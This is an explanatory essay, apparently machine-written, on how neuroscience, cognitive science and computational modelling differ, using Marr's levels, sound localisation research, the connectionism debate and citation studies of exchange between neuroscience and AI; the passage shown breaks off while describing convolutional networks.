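# Neuroscience, cognitive science and computational modelling: why brain-inspired algorithms do not by themselves explain the mind

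## What do neuroscience, cognitive science and computational modelling each study?

Neuroscience studies nervous systems. Cognitive science studies the mind, largely through behaviour: what people perceive, remember, infer and say, how quickly they do it, and which mistakes they make. In computational modelling, researchers build formal systems, usually computer programs, that turn inputs into outputs, and then compare these systems with a person, an animal or a brain.

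The three fields overlap, and many scientists work in more than one. The fields also share terms but use them differently, which causes confusion. Physiologists use "neuron" for a living cell, while programmers use it for a number in a computer's memory. "Learning" can mean a change in the synapses (the junctions through which nerve cells affect one another), a rise in a pupil's test scores, or an adjustment to a program's settings. "Attention" is a mental capacity in psychology, but in the programs behind today's chatbots it is an operation on lists of numbers.

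The shared words cause the most confusion in discussions of brain-inspired algorithms, which are procedures whose designers borrowed, or say they borrowed, from the structure or function of nervous systems. The best known is the artificial neural network, a program made of many simple connected units. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each number by the strength (the "weight") of the connection it came through, adds up the results and passes on a new number that depends on the total. A training procedure sets the weights by running the program on examples, measuring how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough training, the program may recognise faces or translate French as well as a person does, and its internal activity may even resemble recordings from a brain. Whether it then explains how the person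 does it depends on what one wants to know.

### Three enterprises and the fields between them

| | Neuroscience | Cognitive science | Computational modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of study | Nervous systems, from molecules to whole brains | The mind: perception, memory, reasoning, language | A formal system that performs a task or reproduces data |
| Usual methods | Electrodes, brain scans, anatomy, drugs, the study of brain damage | Experiments on choices, errors and response times; analysis of language | Mathematics, programming, simulation |
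| What it produces | Recordings, wiring diagrams, accounts of cells and circuits | Theories of mental representations and procedures | Equations and running programs |
| What counts as success | Showing which parts of the tissue produce an effect, and how | Predicting and explaining behaviour, mistakes included | Depends on the modeller's goal |

The columns show differences in emphasis, but the fields overlap. CARTA's *Neuroscience*, from a research centre on human origins, defines the field as ranging from the evolution and pharmacology of the nervous system to "computational, behavioral and cognitive neuroscience", so neuroscience includes a good deal of modelling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Science* (1996), cognitive science includes neuroscience along with philosophy, psychology, artificial intelligence, linguistics and anthropology, and its central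 hypothesis is that thinking consists of representations in the mind and computational procedures that operate on them.

The bottom right cell is vague because modellers disagree about it. Kording, Blohm and colleagues (2020), in *Appreciating the variety of goals in computational neuroscience*, listed twelve goals a modeller might have, including usefulness in technology, an optimal solution to a stated problem, realism about cells, realism about behaviour, and beauty. They asked 113 researchers to rate 251 of their own papers against the list. On average, interpretability was the most important goal and clinical relevance the least, but the ratings varied widely from paper to paper, and three underlying dimensions accounted for only 51% of the variance. The survey was informal and the sample was not random, so the ranking deserves little weight, but the variation is harder to dismiss. Kording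 and Blohm both use linear systems theory, for example, but Blohm wants a simple description of eye movements, while Kording wants the best possible solution to a computational problem. Anyone who judges Blohm's model by Kording's standard may well wrongly call it a failure.

Several fields combine these approaches, but each leaves a gap. Cognitive scientists built programs that perform mental tasks, but they tested them on behaviour alone and made little use of the brain's anatomy or activity. Cognitive neuroscientists used brain scanners to look for where the components proposed by psychologists are located in the brain. For example, they reliably find regions that respond selectively to faces in people, and monkeys have similar regions. But locating these regions does not explain how the tissue gets from an image to a recognised face. Computational neuroscientists built mathematical models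 of how groups of nerve cells could hold an item in memory or weigh up evidence for a decision. These models are consistent with the biology, but most of them do only simple things.

Cognitive computational neuroscience, the newest label, aims for models that perform real cognitive tasks, use components that a brain could plausibly have, and predict both behaviour and brain activity. The complaint behind this aim dates from 1973, when Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argued that psychologists could go on testing one yes-or-no hypothesis after another without ever finding out how the mind works, and that somebody had to build complete working models. The ambition seems right, but a model can meet one of these demands well and another badly, and people will disagree about which matters more.

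### Marr's three levels

The standard vocabulary for that dispute comes from David Marr, a British neuroscientist who worked on vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Marr (1982) held that nobody completely understands an information-processing device without knowing what problem it solves and why it solves that problem, what procedure it uses, and what physical medium carries out the procedure. Cognitive scientists call these the computational, algorithmic and implementational levels of analysis, respectively.

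Marr's example was a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, he wanted to explain both what the machine does, which is add, and why addition is the right operation. His reason was that addition matches what shoppers would accept as fair. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order of the goods should not affect the bill, and neither should splitting them into two piles and paying for each. Returning an item for a refund should bring its cost back to zero. Those conditions define addition and rule out multiplication, under which a single free item would make the whole bill zero.

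The algorithmic level covers the choice of notation and the steps from input to output. To add 37 and 25 in ordinary digits, a person starts on the right: 7 + 5 is 12, so write 2 and carry 1; then 3 + 2 + 1 is 6, and the answer is 62. In binary notation the same sum is 100101 + 011001 = 111110. A machine could also start at 37 and count up 25 times. All these procedures give 62, so we cannot tell from the answer alone which one a machine used. We might be able to tell from the timing, because counting takes longer as the second number grows, while carrying takes longer as the number of digits grows. Cognitive psychologists routinely rely on such clues because they usually cannot observe the steps directly.

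The implementational level concerns physical parts, such as the gears in an old adding machine or the transistors in a newer one. Marr pointed out that a child who adds from right to left and carries may be following the same procedure as a cash register, even though the two are made of completely different materials. He also gave the example of a computer made of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that plays a perfect game of noughts and crosses.

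Facts at one level limit the options at another. Marr noted that a brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, while a conventional computer has about as many connections as logic gates, so procedures that do many things at once suit brains better than they suit such computers. But many options remain, since devices can add using different procedures and can carry out the same procedure with different parts. This is the main reason why a program's success at a task is, on its own, such weak evidence of how a brain does the same task.

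*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) collects several objections to the scheme. Newell and the psychologist John Anderson argued for splitting the algorithmic level to separate a procedure from the mental architecture that runs it. Some advocates of neural networks as models of the mind doubt that many aspects of human behaviour have a functional explanation. Neural networks also blur the line between procedure and medium, because their "steps" are just the activity of their units, so describing the units partly describes both.

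A model's notation does not fix its level either. A linguist who writes a grammar as a set of rules could be claiming that speakers' brains step through those rules, or only describing which sentences speakers accept. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) leans towards the second kind of reading for symbolic theories of the mind in general. On this view, rules and symbols describe the problem that people solve, and mechanisms closer to artificial neural networks approximate the solution closely but not perfectly. The main evidence is that artificial networks now show many of the behaviours that once seemed to require rules inside the head. This weakens the old argument for inner rules, but it is not yet evidence that people's heads contain anything like these networks.

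### Two meanings of "implementation"

Neuroscientists use "implementation" to mean the cells, synapses and chemicals that carry out a procedure in the brain, while programmers use it to mean a model's code and the chip that runs it. A researcher who writes "we implemented the model in Python" is therefore making no claim about brain tissue, although readers sometimes think so.

An earlier version of Marr's scheme, in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976), had four levels. It included a level between the algorithm and the hardware for the particular mechanisms that carry out the algorithm. In an adding machine, for example, carrying a digit might belong to the algorithm, a toothed wheel that pushes its neighbour on by one notch after each full turn would be a mechanism, and the brass would be the hardware. The three-level version puts the wheel and the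 brass on the same level.

Artificial neural networks make the confusion worse, because their diagrams look like mechanisms. The network typically runs on a graphics chip, which multiplies large tables of numbers and has no component that works like a nerve cell. A modeller may propose that one unit of the network stands for one nerve cell, a thousand of them, or a patch of cortex. This is a hypothesis about brain tissue, so testing it requires measuring a brain, and running the program cannot test it.

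### One problem, pursued by all three

Locating a sound is a good example of how the levels differ, because psychologists, modellers and physiologists have all studied it for decades.

A sound from the right reaches the right ear first. Let *d* be the distance between the ears, *c* the speed of sound, and the angle be the direction of the source measured from straight ahead. For a distant source the extra path to the far ear is *d* sin(angle), so:

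delay = *d* sin(angle) / *c*

With ears 0.2 metres apart, a source at 30 degrees and sound travelling at 343 metres per second, the delay is 0.2 × 0.5 / 343, or about 290 microseconds (millionths of a second). At 90 degrees, the delay reaches its maximum, about 580 microseconds. The formula leaves out the bending of sound around the head, and measurements on people give a maximum nearer 660 microseconds.

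This is analysis at the computational level. The sine of 30 degrees equals the sine of 150 degrees, so a source ahead and to the right produces the same delay as one behind and to the right. No procedure, in a living or artificial listener, can separate the two from a single delay. Turning the head helps, because if the listener turns a little to the right, the delay shrinks for the source in front and grows for the source behind. Human listeners use such changes. In experiments around 1940, Hans Wallach made the cues during head movements match those of a raised source, and people heard the sound from above although it came from ear level.

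Experiments show that people can detect a delay of about 10 microseconds. For a source straight ahead, the formula converts that into a change of direction of about 1 degree, which matches the smallest change people notice there. The sine curve flattens further to the side, so the same delay corresponds to a wider angle. For a source at 75 degrees it is nearly 4 degrees, but people need a change of about 7 degrees to notice it. Geometry therefore explains part of the loss of precision, and the rest presumably comes from the listener. Delays also work best for low-pitched sounds. Above roughly 1,500 cycles per second, the wavelength is so short that the timing of individual waves becomes ambiguous, and listeners depend more on the difference in loudness between the ears. Lord Rayleigh proposed in 1907 that listeners use timing for low-pitched sounds and loudness for high-pitched ones.

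In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress, a psychologist at the University of Texas, proposed a circuit with which a nervous system could measure a ten-thousandth of a second. Fibres from the left and right ears run towards a row of cells from opposite ends. An impulse takes longer to travel down a longer fibre, so the fibres act as delay lines. Each cell is a coincidence detector, which fires strongly only when impulses from both sides arrive together. If a sound reaches the right ear 290 microseconds before the left, the cell that responds most is the one whose fibre from the right takes 290 microseconds longer than its fibre from the left. (At an illustrative conduction speed of 5 metres per second, that is about a millimetre and a half of extra fibre.) The position of the most active cell in the row indicates the direction of the sound.

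Mathematically, the row performs a cross-correlation. Take the signal from the right ear, delay it by some amount τ, multiply it moment by moment by the signal from the left ear and add up the products:

C(τ) = Σ left(*t*) × right(*t* − τ)

The estimated delay is the value of τ that gives the largest total, and each of Jeffress's cells represents one value of τ. Jeffress had proposed both a procedure and a piece of anatomy, though no one had seen that anatomy at the time.

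Studies of barn owls supported Jeffress's idea. Roger Payne showed that barn owls can find a mouse by sound alone, without using its heat or smell. Andrew Moiseff and Masakazu Konishi later played sounds to owls through small earphones, and the birds turned their heads further to the side as the delay between the ears increased. Eric Knudsen and Konishi had meanwhile found a map of auditory space in the owl's midbrain, where neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring directions. In 1988 Catherine Carr and Konishi reported delay lines in a brainstem structure called the nucleus laminaris. Fibres from one ear enter at the top and fibres from the other enter at the bottom, and impulses arrive later the deeper they travel. This arrangement is nearly the same as the one Jeffress had drawn forty years earlier.

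In 2001 David McAlpine and colleagues reopened a question that had seemed settled for mammals as well. Recording from the midbrain of guinea pigs, they found that the delay a cell preferred depended on the pitch it was tuned to, and that each cell's response curve was steepest near the midline. This arrangement would be odd for a map, but it would suit a code in which the animal compares the total activity of two broad groups of cells, one on each side of the brain. The following year Antje Brand, Benedikt Grothe and colleagues recorded from the medial superior olive of gerbils, the part of the mammalian brainstem where timing signals from the two ears first meet. Many cells responded best to delays longer than a gerbil's small head can produce. When the researchers blocked the inhibitory signals reaching the cells, the preferred delays shifted towards zero. On their account, precisely timed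 inhibition sets the preferred delays, which Jeffress had attributed to the length of the fibres.

That account is in dispute too. Tom Franken and colleagues reported in 2015 that gerbil cells still detected coincidences in time with the sound after the researchers blocked inhibition. They traced the internal delay to the cell's own electrical properties, which change with the inputs that arrived just before. Researchers agree that mammals compare the timing at the two ears, but disagree about where the internal delay comes from and whether the brain reads direction from the busiest cells or from the balance between the two sides. Whether Jeffress was wrong depends on the level of analysis. Coincidence detection, the core of his procedure, has held up well, but the anatomy he proposed fits birds much better than small mammals. His circuit also never explained why people who hear a sound and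 its echo locate the sound where the first arrival came from.

Head size and sound frequency may explain the difference between species. In 2004, Nicol Harper and McAlpine calculated which arrangement of cells would represent delays most accurately, and found that it depends on both. Two broad groups work best for small heads and low frequencies, as in the gerbil, while an even spread of preferred delays works best for larger heads and higher frequencies, as in the owl. For humans, the best arrangement is two groups for very low sounds and an even spread for higher ones. The calculation cannot show whether human brainstems are arranged this way.

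Engineers have also solved this problem with computers. *Exploiting Deep Neural Networks and Head Movements for Robust Binaural Localisation* (2019) describes a system that passes two-eared recordings through a model of the ear, computes the cross-correlation and loudness difference in each frequency band, and feeds these to neural networks that output a direction. It also uses simulated head movements. The system solves the same problem as the owl and includes a step equivalent to Jeffress's row of cells, but it contains no biological tissue. It may have less in common with the gerbil.

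Comparing programs with each other raises the same difficulty. Researchers had found different circuits inside neural networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) identifies a single abstract procedure behind those circuits, so whether two networks "do the same thing" depends partly on how coarse a description one accepts. Programs can also behave like each other without behaving like people. *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition* (2022) reports classic listening experiments on several high-performing speech recognisers. In one experiment, which cut up speech and repackaged it with silences, the programs behaved very much like each other but unlike human listeners.

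## How did the three fields separate, and how much do they exchange now?

In the early 1940s a handful of people studied brains, minds and machines as one subject. Two of them were Warren McCulloch, a psychiatrist and physiologist in Chicago, and Walter Pitts, a self-taught logician of about twenty. *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), which they wrote together, treated a nerve cell as a switch that is either on or off. In their model, time moves in steps, and a cell fires if the number of excitatory inputs active at the previous step reached its threshold and no inhibitory input was active. A cell with two excitatory inputs computes "A and B" if its threshold is two, and "A or B" if its threshold is one. Enough such cells together can compute any logical expression built from "and", "or" and "not".

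McCulloch and Pitts tried this out on an illusion. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment can feel hot, while one that stays there feels cold. Leaving out the ordinary heat receptor, their circuit comes down to two rules, where cold(*t*) means that the cold receptor is active at step *t*:

feels hot at *t* = cold(*t* − 3) and not cold(*t* − 2)

feels cold at *t* = cold(*t* − 2) and cold(*t* − 1)

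A touch lasting one step satisfies only the first rule, so the person feels heat. A touch lasting two steps satisfies the second rule, so the person feels cold. Read literally, the rules also give a flash of heat after a long touch ends. A circuit of idealised cells can therefore produce the illusion, but McCulloch and Pitts had no recordings to show that anyone's nervous system contained that circuit.

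The mathematician John von Neumann's 1945 report on the design of the digital computer cited only McCulloch and Pitts in its 49 pages, according to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*. A year later he complained in a letter to Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), that their result had made matters worse. McCulloch and Pitts had proved "in absolute and hopeless generality" that for anything one could define exactly, some nervous mechanism could do it. He thought it followed that observing an organism's behaviour would give no clue to its mechanism unless somebody also examined its cells. The cash register example shows the same difficulty, which von Neumann described nearly forty years before Marr's book.

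Wiener named the common subject cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea was feedback, by which a thermostat or a hand reaching for a glass corrects itself by measuring how far it still is from its goal. Engineers, physiologists, psychologists and anthropologists discussed such ideas at ten conferences that the Macy Foundation paid for between 1946 and 1953. The alliance did not last, and Wiener broke off relations with McCulloch and Pitts in 1952, mostly for personal reasons. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin, Humberto Maturana, McCulloch and Pitts reported that some fibres in the frog's optic nerve responded best to small dark objects moving across its view. The eye was therefore doing much of the analysis that had been attributed to logic in the brain. By then most computer designers had little reason to follow such research, because their machines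 worked well without it.

### The mind without the brain

Cognitive science began with researchers who drew on computing rather than the study of neurons. George Miller, a psychologist at Harvard, later dated its birth to 11 September 1956, the second day of a symposium at MIT. Three of the talks given that day did not depend on any facts about neurons. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented a program that proved theorems in logic. Noam Chomsky argued that no device that chooses each word based only on the words just before it could generate the sentences of English. Miller spoke about the limits of short-term memory, which he put at about seven items.

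In 1958 Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw wrote that they were offering a theory of the information processes in problem solving, and that its neural or electronic mechanisms were a separate matter. Ulric Neisser also set the mechanisms aside in *Cognitive Psychology* (1967), the textbook that gave the field its name. He compared the psychologist to someone who wants to find out how a computer has been programmed and does not much care whether it stores its data in magnetic cores or thin films.

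Studying programs rather than brains was a reasonable choice at the time. Physiologists in 1956 could record from one cell at a time, usually in an anaesthetised animal, and nobody could watch a healthy person's brain while that person solved a logic problem. Programs also gave psychologists a respectable way to talk about processes inside the head, which the behaviourists who then dominated American psychology had discouraged. Philosophers soon argued that if different physical systems can run the same program, then the program is the right thing to study. But the separation was never total. In 1957 William Scoville and Brenda Milner described a patient, known as H.M., who could form almost no new lasting memories after surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes. His case changed psychologists' theories of memory. The Sloan Foundation, which financed much of the early field, commissioned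 a 1978 report that presented cognitive science as a hexagon of six disciplines, with neuroscience at one corner.

The institutions nevertheless developed separately. The Society for Neuroscience dates from 1969 and the Cognitive Science Society from 1979, and each has its own meeting and journal.

*You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1973), Newell's criticism of psychologists, began as a comment on papers by colleagues whose work he admired. He listed 59 phenomena that experimenters had discovered and 24 either-or questions they were using to make sense of them, such as whether a process is serial or parallel and whether learning is gradual or all-or-none. The questions never seemed to get settled, and they became less clear as more results came in.

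In 1966 Saul Sternberg asked people to memorise a few digits and then say whether a test digit was among them. Each extra digit in memory added about 38 milliseconds to the response time, which suggests that people check the digits one at a time. Checking four digits would then take 4 × 38 = 152 milliseconds. But a person could also check all four at once with a fixed supply of effort, which is shared among the remaining checks whenever one ends. If the checking times follow an exponential distribution, the first check ends after 38 milliseconds on average, the next 38 milliseconds after that, and the last at 152. Researchers therefore cannot distinguish the two procedures from average times alone. James Townsend worked out equivalences of this kind in the early 1970s.

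Newell proposed three remedies. Psychologists could build complete processing models, which specify the memory, the basic operations and the control structure that determines what happens next, so that the modeller cannot invent a new mechanism for every experiment. They could take one complex task, such as chess, and explain all of it. Or they could write a single program that performs many tasks, for instance every part of a standard intelligence test. He also warned against averaging over people who use different methods, since the average may not describe any of them.

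Newell's advice led to "cognitive architectures", above all his own Soar and John Anderson's ACT-R, in which one fixed set of mechanisms must account for experiments on memory, arithmetic, driving and much else. These architectures addressed his complaint better than anything else psychologists had produced. But Newell's idea of a complete model covered only information processing. For decades, researchers building these architectures tested them against response times and errors. Anderson's group began to link ACT-R's components to brain regions systematically only around 2000.

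### The neural networks of 1986 and the reply

Networks of simple units became prominent again in 1986, when David Rumelhart, James McClelland and collaborators published the two volumes of *Parallel Distributed Processing*. The approach, known as connectionism, was primarily a theory of the mind. Rumelhart and McClelland were psychologists who wanted to explain how people read words, recall facts from partial clues and learn the past tense of verbs. Their models store knowledge in the weights between units and contain no explicit rules. They described the models as neurally inspired, which left open how closely a unit should correspond to a neuron.

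The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn replied in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They began with the fact, which they called systematicity, that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. The classical view, in which thinking operates on structured symbols, explains this because the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement, so a mind that can build one has what it needs to build the other. But in a simple network with one unit for each thought, neither unit contains "John" as a part, so an engineer can wire the network to have the first without the second. A connectionist can train a network that has both, but they argued that the systematicity then comes from the choice of examples, and the theory does not explain why we never meet people who can think only one of the two thoughts.

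Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore thought that connectionism did not offer a rival theory of cognition. If a network manipulates structured symbols, it is a theory of how brain tissue could implement a classical procedure, and it leaves the classical psychology unchanged. If it does not manipulate such symbols, it fails to explain systematicity.

Paul Smolensky, a contributor to the 1986 volumes, tried to avoid both alternatives. In a small example of his method, John is represented by the numbers (1, 2), Mary by (3, 1), the role of lover by (1, 0) and the role of loved one by (0, 1). The method multiplies each number for a person by each number for that person's role, which gives a small grid, and then adds the two grids. "John loves Mary" has the columns (1, 2) and (3, 1), and "Mary loves John" has the same columns swapped. A network can identify the lover by multiplying the grid by (1, 0).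 If the role patterns contain no zeros, each person's numbers spread over the whole grid and no unit stands for John, but the same kind of multiplication still recovers him. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that a constituent one can recover by calculation plays no causal role in the system, while Smolensky held that the classical description was only approximately true of what the units do.

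Others replied that classical symbols do not guarantee systematicity either, because a programmer can write a grammar that permits "John loves Mary" and forbids "Mary loves John". Classical theorists therefore also need an extra assumption, and theirs is not obviously better than the connectionists'.

Later experiments have changed the dispute but not settled it. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni taught networks commands such as "walk twice" along with the bare word "jump", then tested them on commands such as "jump twice". Even the best network got barely 1% of these right. Five years later they trained a network on a long series of small invented languages, and it learned new words and combined them about as accurately as people did. The network had no built-in rules for symbols. A follower of Fodor can still object that the systematicity came from the training, but some of a child's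 systematicity may also come from training.

### Deep learning becomes an engineering field

In 1987 physiologists, psychologists and engineers still met together, at the first Neural Information Processing Systems conference in Denver. It is now one of the largest machine learning conferences, and most of its papers have nothing to do with nerve cells. A turning point came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a large network in a photo-labelling contest. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. After that, researchers had a score they could improve with more data, more computing power and better training tricks, whether or not a brain used anything similar.

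Companies could afford to build the largest AI models, but most universities could not. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in 2023 that industry's share of these models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. About 70% of new AI PhDs in the United States went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. This shift changed what researchers were paid to work on, though it doesn't prove that AI research moved away from ideas about the brain.

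### Did cognitive science ever become one field?

In *What happened to cognitive science?* (2019), Rafael Núñez and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, concluded that the six disciplines had never merged into a coherent field, and that cognitive psychology had largely absorbed cognitive science. They examined the departments that authors in the journal *Cognitive Science* belonged to, and the fields that its articles cited and that cited them. They also examined the subjects in which professors in cognitive science departments had taken their doctorates, and the courses that undergraduate programmes required. Psychology dominated the publications, and required courses had very little in common across programmes.

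Loet Leydesdorff and Robert Goldstone had already found something similar with a different method, tracing the references in the journal *Cognitive Science* over three decades. They described a mixed field still taking shape in the 1980s, an interdisciplinary one in the 1990s and a return towards cognitive psychology in the 2000s.

The replies filled much of an issue of *Topics in Cognitive Science*. Dedre Gentner, a psychologist who helped to found the field, argued that cognitive science is and should be pluralistic, so its lack of a single core is not a failure. Robert French subtitled his reply "why cognitive science circa 2019 is alive and well". Pablo Contreras Kallens, Rick Dale and Morten Christiansen later objected to using department names as the measure, because someone in a psychology department may have trained in linguistics and spend most of their time programming. They proposed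 instead measuring the mix of expertise among each article's co-authors.

Their objection to the measure is good, but it doesn't affect the finding about courses. Students of cognitive science at two universities may have very little coursework in common, which matters for anyone who cites "cognitive science" as a single authority on how the mind works.

### Where AI sits inside neuroscience

Neuroscience is itself divided. Senden (2026), in *The evolving landscape of neuroscience*, sorted the abstracts of nearly half a million papers from 1999 to 2023 into 175 clusters by topic and counted the citations between them. Papers in some clusters mostly cite others in the same cluster, while other clusters supply ideas and methods to dozens more. According to The Transmitter's *What a bird’s-eye view of half a million papers reveals about neuroscience*, two of the major suppliers are brain-scanning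 research on activity at rest and research on the molecules involved in synaptic change in the hippocampus, a structure important for memory. An AI researcher who "draws on neuroscience" may therefore be drawing on one small community within it.

*A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (Fontaine, 2025) traces AI specifically, using 855,691 papers published in 421 neuroscience journals between 1970 and 2020. About 3% of them (26,374) had an AI term in the title or abstract. A language model turned each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, so that papers with similar content got similar lists. Fontaine then compressed the lists into positions on a flat map and found nine clusters of papers. Within each cluster, he measured how central AI terms were in the network of concepts, and he used citations to track where AI work spread.

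One researcher found that AI and neuroscience were still growing together, and that this growth had been markedly concentrated since the 1990s in research on neurodegenerative diseases. But AI techniques developed in one subfield tended to stay there. Fontaine's group had similarly found that a specialised workforce within neuroscience did most of the AI research.

The 3% is a rough figure. Fontaine left out conference proceedings, where AI researchers publish much of their best work, and papers with fewer than ten citations, which include many recent ones. A keyword search also cannot distinguish a network proposed as a theory of memory from one that sorts brain scans into healthy and diseased. The concentration on diseases such as Alzheimer's suggests that many of the papers use networks for the second purpose, which does not involve a theory of how people think.

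More recent counts show rapid growth in articles that combine AI and neuroscience. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, counted English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. India had the most, with 3,993 articles and 254% growth over the period, followed by the United States with 2,868 (57% growth) and China with 2,839 (144% growth). The American articles were cited more often than the Indian ones, averaging 25.6 citations each compared with 13.4.

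### Tools one way, old concepts the other

The most direct attempt to measure the exchange is *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), a citation analysis published in The Transmitter by Renato Duarte, a computational neuroscientist at the University of Coimbra in Portugal. He found that the connection is real and growing, but narrow. Neuroscience takes mostly tools from AI, and much of what AI takes from neuroscience is classical concepts. In his view, the mechanisms behind AI's recent achievements owe surprisingly little to neuroscience, and today's networks resemble the brain mostly at a conceptual level.

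DeepLabCut, which Alexander Mathis, Mackenzie Mathis and colleagues released in 2018, is an example of an artificial network used as a research tool. It tracks an animal's paws or snout through a video. Because it builds on a network that earlier researchers had trained to label photographs, it needs only about 200 hand-marked frames to do this about as accurately as a person. Laboratories all over the world use it to measure how mice move, not as a model of the mouse's brain. A citation to DeepLabCut is therefore evidence of exchange between the fields, but not evidence that artificial networks explain brains.

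If AI researchers mostly borrow classical concepts from neuroscience, then "brain-inspired" algorithms may often be based on an older textbook account of the brain, and later discoveries have had less chance to influence AI.

In *Why Grounded?*, the opening post of his newsletter, Duarte writes that a model which ignores known physiology is "explaining a different system", and he promises critiques of lazy claims about brain-inspired AI, so he is likely to be slow to count a loose analogy as influence. But Gershman (2024) went further than he did in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, concluding that AI researchers took loose inspiration from the brain while ideas flowed mostly the other way. Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022), by contrast, called neuroscience an important driver of progress in AI in *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*,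 a paper written to argue for more investment in research joining the two.

Two commentaries on Duarte's analysis appear on The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* page. The first, "Citation graphs may underestimate neuroscience's influence on AI", proposes following the people who carried ideas between the fields, an approach it describes as less quantitative. There are many candidates, including Hinton, who took his first degree in experimental psychology, and Demis Hassabis, who finished a doctorate on memory and imagination in cognitive neuroscience shortly before he co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010. What such people learned about brains may have shaped which problems they chose and which ideas they persisted with, but reference lists would not record this. However, a career shows only that someone had the opportunity to carry an idea across. A historian would need notebooks, letters or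 early drafts to show that they did.

The disagreement between Duarte and the second commentary, "The rising absolute number of neuro-inspired AI papers represents a substantial footprint", may be smaller than it looks. To use invented figures, if 100 of 10,000 AI papers draw on neuroscience in one year and 500 of 100,000 do so ten years later, the number has grown fivefold while the share has halved, from 1% to 0.5%. A neuroscientist looking for collaborators should care about the number, while someone asking what drives AI as a whole should care about the share.

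The same commentary points out that many design choices in current AI tools parallel supposed properties of the brain. These parallels are weaker evidence of influence, because engineering and evolution may have produced similar solutions to the same problem, and researchers can notice a resemblance after the fact.

*Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), an interview with David Sussillo in The Transmitter, covers how neuroscience and AI parted and where they might meet again. Sussillo is a computational neuroscientist who has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs, with an appointment at Stanford University, and he co-wrote the 2022 call for investment. According to the magazine, AI may help neuroscience in the short term, and neuroscience may still have insights to offer AI in the long term. The short-term claim fits Duarte's finding about tools.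 The long-term claim is a forecast, which counts of past citations can neither confirm nor refute.

### What a citation records

A citation records that an author chose to acknowledge a particular work. Enough citations can show which groups read each other's work, which way the citations run, and whether they are increasing. They are good evidence of whether two fields are in contact, and better evidence than the recollections of people with a stake in the answer.

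Citation counts are poor evidence of how much one field has influenced another. The sociologist Robert Merton noted that people stop citing the most successful ideas because everyone takes them for granted, which he called obliteration by incorporation. Few people who train a neural network today, for example, cite McCulloch and Pitts. Citations can just as easily overstate influence, because authors cite works they have hardly read, works they disagree with and works that a reviewer told them to add. The Transmitter's *What are the most-cited neuroscience papers from the past 30 years?* (2025) calls citations an imperfect measure of scientific value, and notes that some papers are cited often because they offer a useful technique and others because people argue about them.

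The results also depend on how the analyst assigns papers to fields. Chance, Aimone and colleagues (2020), in *Crossing the Cleft*, observed that recent advances such as reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, often look closer to psychology or cognitive neuroscience than to the study of cells. If an AI researcher cites a psychologist's paper on reward, the citation adds to the count for neuroscience only if the analyst classifies that paper as cognitive neuroscience rather than psychology.

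## How much of a brain-inspired algorithm comes from the brain?

To find out how much of an algorithm comes from the brain, one has to compare its parts with what physiologists and psychologists knew when it was designed, and then check which parts make it perform well.

The best-known argument that AI draws heavily on neuroscience is *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by Hassabis, Kumaran and two colleagues, all then at DeepMind. After surveying the history of the two fields, they argued that a better understanding of brains "could play a vital role in building intelligent machines". Zador and colleagues also saw neuroscience as a driver of AI, and called for investment in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023). They proposed an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial animal would pass by handling its surroundings as skilfully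 as its living counterpart does.

Samuel Gershman, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, examined the history behind such claims in the journal *Biological Cybernetics*. He argues that researchers cannot infer a computational principle directly from recordings of brain activity, because they have to know what kind of structure to look for. Neuroscientists have usually got that knowledge from other fields. For example, theories of efficient coding in the senses came from Claude Shannon's work on communication, and models of memory as a network settling into a stable state came from statistical physics. But an idea borrowed from physics can still reach AI through a model of the brain, so Gershman also examined two algorithms that people often cite as successes of brain inspiration.

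### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network is an artificial neural network, used mainly for images, in which each unit receives input from only a small patch of the picture. The network that won the 2012 photo-labelling contest was convolutional.

The physiology behind it dates from the late 1950s, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while shining spots and bars of light on a screen. Each cell they called "simple" responded to light in one small region, its receptive field. Light in some parts of the region excited the cell and light in neighbouring parts inhibited it, so a typical simple cell responded best to a bar or edge at a particular angle. In 1962 they described "complex" cells, which also respond best to a particular angle but do so wherever the bar falls within a somewhat larger region. They suggested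 that a complex cell combines signals from several simple cells that respond best to the same angle in slightly different places.

Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, turned this scheme into a program, the neocognitron, in 1980. He kept the small receptive fields and the two kinds of cell, with one layer detecting patterns and the next tolerating small shifts in their position. He stacked several pairs of these layers so that later cells covered more of the image and responded to more complicated shapes.

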